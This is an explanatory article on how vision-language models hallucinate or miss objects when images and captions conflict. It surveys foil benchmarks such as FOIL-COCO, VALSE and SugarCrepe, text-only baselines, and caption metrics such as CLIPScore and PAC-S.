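# How vision-language models respond to swapped and absent objects in images and captions

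## How a vision-language model describes an image, and how it can name the wrong object

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, and discuss pictures. Most of what the models write fits the image, but they sometimes name objects that are not in it. These objects usually suit the scene. For example, a model describing a ski slope is more likely to invent a snowboard than a teapot. This suggests that the model may rely on what usually appears in similar texts and scenes, and only loosely on the image itself. Experimenters test this by making the image and text disagree and checking which one the answer follows.

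### From pixels to words

Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through layers where each vector picks up information from the others. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square. Averaging over neighbouring patches then leaves 256 vectors, so each vector stands for a square 56 pixels wide, and one that covers the thin tip of a ski also covers a good deal of the snow around it.

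The language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector. The encoder's vectors are not compatible with these, so a projection converts them into vectors called visual tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the simplest kind of projection for LLaVA, an early open VLM. They multiplied each image vector Z by one learned matrix W, and the product H = W·Z has the same length as a word vector. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that also merges each 2-by-2 block of image vectors into one. Qwen3-VL separately adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

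Some newer models drop the separate encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), Gemma 4 12B Unified projects raw pixels straight into the language model, with one visual token for each square of 48 by 48 pixels.

The Qwen Team started with a language model and a vision encoder that were already trained. It first trained only the network connecting them, on about 67 billion tokens, and later trained the parts jointly. The language model had therefore learned strong patterns in which words follow which before it received any images.

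Inside the language model, visual and text tokens sit in one sequence. At each layer, attention gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on (usually the earlier ones) and mixes their vectors in those proportions. This is how the word "skis" in a question can pick up information from the part of the picture where the skis are. The weights are a poor guide to what information the model used. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports that attention moves rapidly away from image tokens in the deeper layers. This might mean that those layers underuse the image, or that the text tokens already contain the relevant visual information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when image tokens were removed from LLaVA models, many tokens with high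 attention weights did not matter for naming the object.

After the last layer, a component called the language modelling head gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

P(answer | image, prompt) = P(word 1 | image, prompt) × P(word 2 | image, prompt, word 1) × …

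Suppose a model has written "A person with a backpack on" so far. In this example, with invented numbers, it might give "skis" a probability of 0.5, "a" (on the way to "a snowboard") 0.3, and divide the rest among other continuations. The image affects the caption only by changing such probabilities, and no step compares the finished sentence with the picture. Once "a snowboard" is in the caption, the model also uses those words to predict every later word.

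### Models that only score a pair

A contrastive model only scores how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces a single vector, and CLIP outputs the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. CLIP can use these scores to rank captions for an image, or images for a caption, but it cannot write a caption or answer a question.

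Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They then trained CLIP on an easier task, which was to pick out the N true pairs among the N × N possible pairings of a batch of N images and their N captions. This training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of the others. A caption from another photograph usually differs from the right one by far more than one word, so the model gets little practice at telling "skis" from "snowboard". The same applies to generative models that use CLIP's vision encoder, such as LLaVA.

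### One photograph, four changes

Suppose a photograph shows a person on skis with a backpack, and there is no snowboard in it. An experimenter can make the image and text conflict in four ways. In each case, it is clear how a grounded model, one whose words depend on the content of the image, should answer.

| Change | Example | Grounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| One word of the caption is wrong | "A person with a backpack on a snowboard." Does this fit the photograph? | No, the person is on skis |
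| The question names an absent object | "What colour is the snowboard?" | There is no snowboard |
| A bear replaces the person in the image | "Is there a person?" and "Are there skis?" | No to the person, yes to the skis |
| The image is missing | "What is the person carrying?" | No image arrived, so there is no way to tell |

A contrastive model can be tested only on tasks that provide both an image and a caption. It passes the wrong-word test if it scores the true caption higher than the false one.

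The colour question is harder than "Is there a snowboard?" because it assumes there is a snowboard, and any direct answer accepts that mistake. Replacing the person with a bear also removes the most familiar reason for skis to be in the picture, although the skis stay where they were. If the model receives no image, answering "a backpack" is still a failure, even though the photograph happens to contain one.

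### Wrong objects and missed objects

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image or, when asked, saying that it is there. A missed object is the opposite error: the object is there, and the model denies it or leaves it out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention in *Causal-HalBench* that a model might overlook skis under a bear's paw because no human is around. A model that writes "snowboard" for "skis" in a caption makes both errors. Omissions are harder to judge than hallucinations because nobody expects a caption to list everything, so the clearest evidence of missed objects comes from direct questions. The two errors also need separate counts because a model can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, a model that answers "no" to every question never hallucinates, but it misses every object that is present.

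A model may name the wrong object because it misperceives the image, as when skis seen end-on look like a board. Two learned habits can also produce the same wrong word.

A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that text alone makes likely. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) expresses it as an inequality in which the wrong answer is more probable than the right one, given only the question. Co-occurrence bias is a tendency to report an object because it often appears with others that are in the image. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found this in a model's scores for candidate words as it captioned an image of a remote control, a bed and a person. "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects because they often appear near remote controls. In the skiing photograph, the wording of "What colour is the snowboard?" makes a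 colour a likely answer, while the snowy slope may suggest a snowboard even if no one has mentioned one.

Different types of question can help distinguish these causes. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a benchmark with questions about objects that are present, absent objects unrelated to the scene, and absent objects that would suit it. Mistakes on the unrelated objects point to poor perception. A model that answers those questions correctly but fails on the plausible objects is probably relying on co-occurrence. Further questions about an attribute of the plausible absent object, like the colour question, add the false assumption that the object is present.

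Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, separate the causes differently. They take a caption with a hallucinated object, replace the image with a blank grey one, and check whether the model still predicts the same word at that point. If it does, they class the error as language-based. This division is useful but rough, because the earlier words of the caption remain in place. If the model wrote "slope" and "goggles" because of the image, and those words then led it to write "snowboard", the scene contributed to the error through the text. *HII-DPO* (2026) makes a related point about training, which is that objects that keep appearing in the same kind of scene can shape the language prior itself. Scene associations and the language prior are therefore better treated as overlapping influences than as competing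 explanations.

In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the language prior by having models fill the gap in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the image shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. From the text alone, a model may give "volleyball" a higher probability than the correct word, "soccer". The score is the higher probability divided by the sum of the two, so text-only probabilities of 0.6 for "volleyball" and 0.2 for "soccer" would give 0.75. In all five models tested, higher scores were associated with more wrong completions when the image was included.

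Fang and colleagues also asked the models simple questions about the same images. In the cases where Gemma 3 4B stuck to its text-only mistake, it still answered correctly 92.9% of the time when asked whether the correct activity (soccer, in the example) was in the image. They conclude that a model can recognise the evidence and then override it. The figure is weaker support than it appears, because the right answer to that question is always "yes". On questions where the right answer was "no", such as whether the women were playing volleyball, the model was correct only 16.1% of the time. A tendency to answer "yes" would produce both results, but it would not so easily explain why the same model answered 59.8% of the "no" questions correctly in the cases where it had used the image to correct itself.

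### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

The habits that produce wrong answers also produce right ones when an image shows something typical. Most people on skis are on snow, so a model that says a skier is on snow has given little evidence that it used the image. Many questions in VQA, an early dataset of questions about images, could be answered correctly in this way. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019). To address this, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar images that call for different answers, so a program that ignores the image gets at most one of the two right.

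Models can still answer many questions in newer tests without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of the items correctly in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions can be answered from general knowledge or are worded so that only one option is plausible. A test's format can also reveal the answers. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option test with a fixed layout, where guessing would score 20%.

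A model can also answer correctly by luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly with no image. This count is generous, because one lucky guess among five is enough and many of the questions offered answer options. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra without images passed 67 at least once in three tries, but only 4 on all three. One of its lucky answers was about which side of a player a puck passed, a question the same model got wrong every time when it had the image.

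A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of grounding. Stronger evidence is an answer that changes when the relevant part of the image changes and the question stays the same, or a score well above that of a blind baseline, a predictor that is not given the image.

### COCO and the basic statistics

Most of these tests use photographs from one collection, COCO. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 images of everyday scenes, outlined each labelled object, and added five written captions to each image. They defined 91 object categories and released labels for 80. Those 80 include person, backpack, skis, snowboard and bear, as the class list in *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) confirms, so COCO's labels are enough to answer every object question in the skiing example.

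Three features of COCO affect the studies built on it. First, its images often show different kinds of objects together, because Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid pictures of single objects. The average image has 3.5 categories and 7.7 separate objects. Second, the labels omit 11 categories, including hats, shoes, mirrors and windows, so a caption may correctly mention a skier's hat that has no label. Third, some labels are uncertain. Lin and colleagues had eight workers check each image for categories, but still noted that even experts often disagreed about whether an object was present.

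COCO is used to train models as well as test them. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples by giving COCO captions and object positions to a text-only version of GPT-4, which wrote as if it could see the pictures. GPT-4 inferred any details it added from this text, and LLaVA then learned from them.

Chance level, precision and recall recur in these studies. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, so it falls when the model hallucinates objects. Recall is the share of the objects actually present that the model confirms, so missed objects lower it. Precision and recall differed widely when Li and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about 500 visible objects and 500 that they had covered with a black patch. The model answered "yes" to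 477 of the visible objects and 255 of the covered ones, which gave a recall of 95.4% and a precision of 65.2%. Its overall accuracy was 72.2%, even though it was wrong about more than half of the covered objects.

AUROC applies to detectors that score each answer or word by how likely it is to be an error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing gives 50%.

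## Captions with one wrong word

The simplest way to make a text disagree with an image is to change one word of a true caption, as when "skis" becomes "a snowboard" in the skiing example. Researchers call the false version a foil. The experimenter knows exactly which word is wrong, and because the rest of the caption still fits the image, a model can't pass by roughly matching text to scene. But changing a word also changes the text itself, so a model may be able to spot the foil without using the image. Other researchers exposed this weakness within a year of the design's best-known use.

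### Building FOIL-COCO

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, applied the design to COCO. Their dataset, FOIL-COCO, has 297,268 entries on 97,847 photographs. Each entry combines a photograph with a true caption and a foil. They built the dataset in four steps.

1. They took the 73 COCO categories with usable one-word names and paired each with the others in its supercategory, COCO's term for a broader group such as animals or vehicles. Bicycle pairs with motorcycle, for example, and bird with dog. This gave 472 pairs of an original word and a replacement.
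2. They split the pairs at random, 256 for training and 216 for testing, so that a model could not pass by memorising which word replaces which.
3. They swapped the words in the captions. They replaced a word only if more than one of the image's captions used it, which suggests that the object is easy to see. The replacement also had to be missing from the image's object labels. This step produced about 3.3 million candidate foils.
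4. They kept the hardest candidates, meaning those that Neuraltalk, a captioning model trained on COCO, rated as most probable for the image.

Skis and snowboards both belong to the sports group, so the skiing foil above is the kind of caption these steps produce.

### Judging, finding and correcting the error

Shekhar and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, a model receives an image and one caption and decides whether the caption is correct. In the second, it receives a foil and has to find the wrong word. In the third, it is also told which word is wrong and has to choose the correct word from the list of original words.

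The researchers tested three models. Two were designed to answer questions about images. The stronger of these, HieCoAtt, shifts its attention back and forth between image and text, while LSTM + norm I multiplies a vector for the image by a vector for the text. The third model, IC-Wang, writes captions. The blind baseline was a network trained on the captions alone. For comparison, 738 people judged 984 image-caption pairs, with three judgements per pair. The table gives accuracy on the first task.

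| | True captions | Foils | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91.24% | 94.52% | 92.89% |
| HieCoAtt | 91.89% | 36.38% | 64.14% |
| LSTM + norm I | 92.02% | 34.51% | 63.26% |
| Blind baseline | 86.20% | 25.04% | 55.62% |
| IC-Wang | 38.98% | 45.44% | 42.21% |

HieCoAtt's overall score of 64.14% is the average of two very different results. The model recognised 91.89% of the true captions but caught only 36.38% of the foils. Half of the captions were true, so a model that always answered "correct" would have scored 50% overall while catching no foils. HieCoAtt also favoured "correct", giving that answer for nearly two thirds of the foils, and the overall score alone does not show this.

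Shekhar and colleagues had IC-Wang replace each word of a caption in turn with its own prediction, and counted the caption as a foil if any replacement made it more probable. By this rule, the model rejected most of the true captions and accepted foils more often than true captions. This may be partly because the fourth construction step selected foils to which another captioning model had assigned a high probability.

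On the second task, HieCoAtt found the wrong word 38.79% of the time when it had to choose among the nouns, compared with 23.25% for guessing. People found it in 97% of the foils they had recognised. On the third task, IC-Wang chose the right correction 22.16% of the time. The two question-answering models did so less than 5% of the time, and chance was 1.38%. Shekhar and colleagues concluded that the models failed to integrate vision and language.

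People did slightly worse on true captions than on foils, partly because some of COCO's captions contain mistakes, such as one that mentions a "drown and white dog". People also unanimously accepted a few foils. In one, the swap replaced the colour "orange" with "banana", so the caption described "blue and banana" birds.

### The hardest word pairs

Shekhar and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that both question-answering models made more mistakes when the original word and its replacement were close in meaning, and when either word was common in the captions. They suggest that the models may be biased towards common objects and "see" them everywhere.

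The results for individual word pairs are stranger. HieCoAtt caught none of the foils in which "airplane" replaced "motorcycle" or "train", and LSTM + norm I caught none in which "airplane" replaced "motorcycle" or "bicycle", even though aeroplanes look little like any of these vehicles. HieCoAtt also caught every foil in which "handbag" replaced "tie" but none with the reverse swap.

If the model had been comparing objects with the image, it should not have found one direction trivial and the other impossible. It could produce this pattern without the image by accepting captions that contain "tie" and rejecting captions that contain "handbag". Some of these pairs may be based on few captions, so they are only weak evidence. A year later, a re-analysis gave much stronger evidence that individual words revealed which captions were foils.

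### A text-only model that scored 89%

Shekhar and colleagues took the blind baseline's score of 55.62% as proof that "language bias is minimal" in their dataset. But a blind baseline can show only that one text-only model failed, and a better one may succeed.

In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a small neural network on only the words in each caption, without the image or the word order. It correctly classified 89.33% of all captions and 90.34% of the foils. A text-only network that processed the words in order, the same general type as the original blind baseline, classified 85.07% of captions correctly. Madhyastha and colleagues then checked which word had most influenced each of the first network's decisions, and in 96.56% of cases it was the foil word. In "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", for instance, it was "ball".

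Using different word pairs for training and testing did not prevent this, because the individual words could still appear in both. Of the 73 words, 70 served as replacements in training and 71 in testing. As an invented example, suppose "glove" appears in 1,000 foils and only 100 true captions. A model that rejects every caption containing "glove" would be right about 91% of them, whichever word "glove" replaced. The fourth construction step may have made the problem worse if Neuraltalk repeatedly favoured the same replacements.

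Madhyastha and colleagues also built models that used the image in a very simple form. An object detector counted each of COCO's 80 object types in the image, and the network received these counts along with the caption's words. If the caption mentions a snowboard and the snowboard count is zero, the caption is probably a foil. This model scored 95.14%. With COCO's own labels in place of the detector, it scored 96.45%, above the human majority. The labels are an unusually strong hint because Shekhar and colleagues had used them to choose the replacements, but the detector used only the pixels and did almost as well.

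These results undercut the original conclusion. A model can score 89% on FOIL-COCO from the words alone, so a high score does not show that it used the image. Even a model that does use the image can pass by comparing two lists of objects, which requires far less than the fine-grained understanding of text and image that Shekhar and colleagues wanted to test.

The low scores of the 2017 models are also harder to interpret. Shekhar and colleagues' simple model, which joined image features to text features, scored 61.07%, while Madhyastha and colleagues' version of the same design scored about 87%, so some of the original failure may have come from how the models were trained. Adding object counts to the text removed about two thirds of the remaining errors, so the image was useful. According to Madhyastha and colleagues, Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias in FOIL-COCO and were working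 on a fix.

Researchers still use the dataset, for example to test automatic caption scores in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025). *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes an extension, ALOHa, which covers a wider range of objects, especially those that are rare in captioning models' training data.

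### VALSE: foils beyond nouns

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) contains foils for six features of language: existence, plurals, counting, spatial relations, actions and pronoun reference. In one foil, "There are four zebras" becomes "There are six zebras". In another, a cat plays with a knife "underneath" a table instead of "on" it.

They distinguish two kinds of text cue: differences in how often words appear in foils and in true captions, as in FOIL-COCO, and foils that describe something unlikely. They kept word frequencies roughly equal in captions and foils to address the first. To address the second, they had language models suggest replacements for the relations and actions, so that the new words would suit the sentence.

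A foil also has to be false. If "A mother scolds her son" is true, then "A mother talks to her son" is also true and cannot serve as a foil. For relations and plurals, Parcalabescu and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only foils that contradicted the caption. Finally, three people looked at each image with both sentences, without knowing which was which. An item was kept if at least two people picked only the caption as accurate, and 87.7% of the items passed.

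To check for remaining cues, Parcalabescu and colleagues gave each pair to GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early text-only language models, and counted the sentence each model predicted better as its choice. On a sample from FOIL-COCO, GPT-1 chose the true caption 77.5% of the time and GPT-2 80.7%. Neither had trained on foils, so they were relying on plausibility and could not have learned which words the dataset favours. CLIP did best of the five image-and-text models tested, scoring 88.8% on the same sample, which is 39 points above chance but only 8 above GPT-2.

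On most of VALSE's own tests, the text-only models scored close to 50%. Spatial relations were an exception, with GPT-1 scoring 77.2% and the best model with access to the image scoring 67.7%. Choosing the more likely sentence therefore worked better than anything the image-and-text models did. Parcalabescu and colleagues note that some unusual combinations of preposition and noun are hard to avoid when software generates the foils. The strongest image-and-text model, ViLBERT 12-in-1, did much better on existence (95.6%), which tests only whether an object is present.

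### SugarCrepe: balancing the text cues

In other benchmarks from the same period, the wording of the captions made the right answer even easier to guess without the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined several of these in *SugarCrepe*. The benchmarks used fixed rules to replace, swap or shuffle words, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse." The researchers tested two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, by always choosing the caption that the model rated higher. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, one of these text-only models beat all 17 CLIP models they tested.

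Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items based on COCO captions, 1,652 of which replace an object. ChatGPT wrote the foils, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and the researchers removed any that still described the image correctly. They then balanced the remaining text cues. For each pair, they calculated two gaps:

plausibility gap = plausibility(true caption) − plausibility(foil)

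grammar gap = grammar(true caption) − grammar(foil)

They placed the pairs on a grid according to these two gaps and compared each cell with its mirror image on the other side of zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true caption scores higher by a certain amount in 60 pairs and the foil scores higher by the same amount in 20. The procedure keeps all 20 and a random 20 of the 60. The foil then scores higher in plausibility and in grammar as often as the true caption does.

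On SugarCrepe's object replacements, the plausibility model fell to 49.39% and the grammar model to 50.00%. The best CLIP model scored 96.85%, and people scored 100%. CLIP's score is much better evidence that a model uses the image than any score on FOIL-COCO, because the two obvious text strategies no longer work. But SugarCrepe is balanced only for plausibility and grammar, so a classifier trained on its text might still find other cues, as one did on FOIL-COCO.

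The object replacements are also fairly easy. ChatGPT had instructions to make the new scene as different as possible, so bears playing in the water became ducks. FOIL-COCO, by contrast, replaced each object with another from the same supercategory. The same CLIP models did far worse when the foil changed a relation (75% at best) or swapped two objects already in the caption (67% at best).

Hsieh and colleagues also showed that text cues can make training look more useful than it is. They fine-tuned CLIP to reject captions in which fixed rules had replaced words. On test captions altered by such rules, it scored 94.51%, compared with 77.06% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's replacements, the gap was much smaller, at 88.27% compared with 84.76%, so most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognize captions altered by rules.

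### Generative models on single-word foils

Unlike CLIP, a generative VLM can take both captions in one prompt and choose between them, or judge a single caption as FOIL-COCO originally required. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tried both with four VLMs of 7 billion parameters each. None of the four received extra training on foils. These are the results on FOIL-COCO's nouns:

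| Model | Chose the true caption over the foil | Accepted the true caption alone | Rejected the foil alone | Overall on single captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 98% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 98% | 34% | 98% | 66% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 96% | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 98% | 93% | 77% | 85% |

When shown both captions, all four models were nearly perfect. When shown only one, BakLLaVA rejected it whether it was true or false. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral have the same design but different language models. The Vicuna version accepted most foils, as HieCoAtt had seven years earlier, while the Mistral version rejected most true captions.

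Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap between the two formats to language priors, since a model that sees both captions can pick the more natural one. Language priors probably explain part of the gap, given that GPT-2 scored 80.7% on FOIL-COCO pairs without images. But a forced choice also cancels out any general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". BakLLaVA may have had enough information to tell the captions apart and still rejected each one when shown it alone. The paired format therefore overstates how reliably a model will reject a false caption, while the single format can understate its ability to tell captions apart. People usually give these models one description at a time, so the single-caption results are closer to practice.

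*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on Italian captions for 100 videos. The foils change a word or short phrase, so that a girl walks "on a path" instead of "on a carpet". When the models had to choose between the true caption and a spatial foil, both were right 69% of the time. For foils that changed the cause of an event, Qwen2.5-VL scored 84% and LLaVA-OneVision 83%. Both models did worse without the video, so they used it to some extent.

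Testa and colleagues also scored the models by which full sentence they assigned the higher probability. This barely changed the spatial and causal results, but accuracy on foils about the order of events fell from 77% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 73% to 44% for LLaVA-OneVision, both below chance. These foils replace phrases such as "right after" with "before", and a model that generally assigns one of those phrases a higher probability will favour it regardless of the video. Whether a model appears to understand the order of events can therefore depend on how its choice is measured.

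### True and false statements about the same image

A model that judges captions one at a time can contradict itself. It may agree that the person in an image is on skis and then, asked separately, agree that the same person is on a snowboard. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues measure this in *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) with a benchmark called M2CQA. It has 9,990 items, each with an image from one of 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, one true statement and two false ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. Each statement is given in English, Modern Standard Arabic, and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects.

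GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question for each image. Mousi and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the images, and discarded any that both answered correctly. This filter removed the most obvious text cues, but kept questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. GPT-4.1 then turned the remaining questions' options into separate statements.

The main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR):

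CFHR = (A − B) / A

A is the share of items where the model accepts the true statement, and B is the share where it also rejects both false ones. CFHR is therefore the chance that a model that accepts the true statement also accepts at least one false one. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic and had a CFHR of 30%, so it judged all three statements correctly for about 65% of the items. A model that guessed at random would have a CFHR of 75%, because it would reject both false statements a quarter of the time.

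The table gives the results when models answered only "true" or "false". Fanar-Oryx and AIN are models with extra training on Arabic.

| Model | True statements accepted, English | CFHR, English | True statements accepted, dialects | CFHR, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 10% | 88% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 19% | 93% | 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 12% | 71% | 15% |
| AIN | 93% | 14% | 97% | 79% |

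In English, the four models scored almost the same on true statements, but Gemma 3's CFHR was nearly twice Qwen3-VL's. In the dialects, AIN had the best score on true statements but a CFHR worse than guessing, because it accepted most statements, including 62% of the false ones. Fanar-Oryx, by contrast, rejected many true statements, which kept its CFHR low. Mousi and colleagues warn that CFHR means little without the score on true statements.

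CFHR is meant to measure errors that a model makes after it appears to understand the image. But a model that says "true" to nearly everything, as AIN does, can get the true statements right without understanding the image. The difference between languages is also hard to interpret, because software translated the Arabic statements and unnatural wording may account for some of the extra errors.

The prompt also affected the rate. When AIN had to answer first and then justify itself, its CFHR in the dialects fell from 79% to 43%. The justification came after the answer and so cannot have informed it, which means the instruction itself must have caused the drop. Asking for reasoning before the answer often raised the rate compared with answering first. Fanar-Oryx's CFHR in the dialects, for example, rose from 11% to 39%. Mousi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning brings in outside considerations.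 In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B identified the star anise in a biryani but rejected the true statement about it on the grounds that the spice is not typical of Middle Eastern cooking. The effect is less general than they claim, since Gemma 3 27B had a lower CFHR with reasoning first in every language tested.

### Errors written by people

Rules or language models produced nearly all the foils described so far, and each method left its own traces in the text. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked people to write the errors instead. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 1,600 of these answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of them, each with one deliberate type of error, such as an invented object or a wrong count, and the other 1,200 are machine translations that people checked and corrected. The answers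 are free-form, so the error can be a longer phrase and the rest of the text is not copied from a true caption. For comparison, SHEEP includes 18,400 answers from five VLMs, and three annotators marked the errors in every answer.

The human-written errors are meant for testing error detectors without depending on the mistakes of particular models, which soon go out of date. Annotators agreed with one another more on the human-written errors than on the VLMs' errors. The human-written errors were also somewhat easier to classify. Gemma 3 27B identified the type of error, or its absence, in 66% of the human-written answers and in 46% to 57% of the answers from each VLM. Mickus and colleagues then compared ten VLMs as judges across the four languages. The correlation between scores on the human-written answers and scores on each VLM's answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, so a judge that did well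 on one tended to do well on the other.

Human-written text also contains clues to its source. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of letters and words could often distinguish human-written answers from VLMs' answers, although it could identify some of the VLMs just as easily. If a test combined human-written errors with correct answers by VLMs, a detector could pass by recognising whether a person or a VLM wrote the text, much as the text-only model passed FOIL-COCO by recognising the replaced words.

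## Automatic scores for how well a caption fits an image

When a model writes captions, nobody knows in advance which words are wrong, and checking thousands of captions by hand is slow. Researchers therefore use automatic scores, which rate how well a caption fits an image with one number. According to Vo, no score for faithfulness to the image has become standard. The scores in this section rate the caption as a whole, unlike CHAIR and ALOHa, which count individual objects.

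A score is useful for detecting wrong objects only if it drops when the correct word "skis" in a caption is replaced with "a snowboard". FOIL-COCO makes this easy to check because it pairs true captions with foils, which are copies with one wrong object word. The check counts how often the true caption scores higher than its foil.

### Word overlap with reference captions

The oldest scores compare a caption only with reference captions and don't use the image. For COCO, the references are the five descriptions that people wrote for each photograph. CIDEr is the best of these scores at spotting foils. It splits each caption into short sequences of words and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the collection, so "a person" counts for less than "skis". It then computes the cosine similarity between the caption's weights and those of each reference.

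CIDEr penalises true captions that are worded differently from the references. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, a 2025 survey, reports an average CIDEr of 87.6 when one human caption of each COCO image was scored against the others. Show and Tell, a 2015 captioning model, scored 97.2. Length affects the score even more. LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6 when asked for brief captions, which averaged 14.5 words, and 0.3 when it wrote about 50 words. The longer captions may contain more errors, but the score would have fallen sharply even without them, because the references are only about ten words long.

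### CLIPScore and the blurred noun

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, removed the need for references by using CLIP's similarity between image and text. CLIP converts the image into a vector v and the caption, with "A photo depicts" in front of it, into a vector c. The score is:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosines usually fall between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1 without changing which caption ranks higher. On a set of 5,664 images with expert ratings, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 51.2, compared with 43.9 for CIDEr (100 would be perfect agreement).

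Here is how a foil might fare, with invented numbers:

| Caption | Cosine | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| "A person with a backpack on skis" | 0.310 | 0.775 |
| "A person with a backpack on a snowboard" | 0.304 | 0.760 |

The wrong noun lowers the score by only 0.015. We can imagine that the person, the backpack and the outdoor setting contribute 0.250 to both cosines, while "skis" adds 0.060 and "snowboard" 0.054. CLIP doesn't add up words like this, but its text encoder does have to fit the whole caption into one vector, which has 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. Most of what that vector represents is the same for both captions. The part that differs is also small, because CLIP's training rarely required it to tell skis from snowboards.

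The image is also represented as a single vector, on which a pair of skis may have little influence. Comparing the two vectors can therefore miss an error even if the encoder registered the object. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) supports this explanation. It cites earlier work in which CLIPScore picked the caption without hallucinations only 10–20% of the time on a dataset called OHD-Caps. A finer-grained version of the score, F-CLIPScore, raised accuracy by 39.6% with no further training of the vision encoder.

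### PAC-S: more examples of what matches

CLIP learned from text found on the web, much of it alt-text, and *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) notes that such text differs considerably from image captions. Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, tried to correct for this with a score called PAC-S. They continued CLIP's training on COCO and gave each image-caption pair two generated companions. BLIP, a captioning model, wrote another caption for the photograph, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew another image from the human caption. The training objective combines three losses:

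L = L(real image, real caption) + 0.05 × L(generated image, real caption) + 0.1 × L(real image, generated caption)

Each loss has the same form as in CLIP's original training. Sarto and colleagues trained only the final projections of the two encoders. PAC-S uses the same formula as CLIPScore, with a scaling factor of 2 instead of 2.5.

The generated data consist only of additional matching captions and images. For the skiing photograph, the model might get a second correct caption and a second picture of a skier, but not a caption whose only error is the word "snowboard". The mismatches still come from other images in the batch, so PAC-S gets little direct training on foils.

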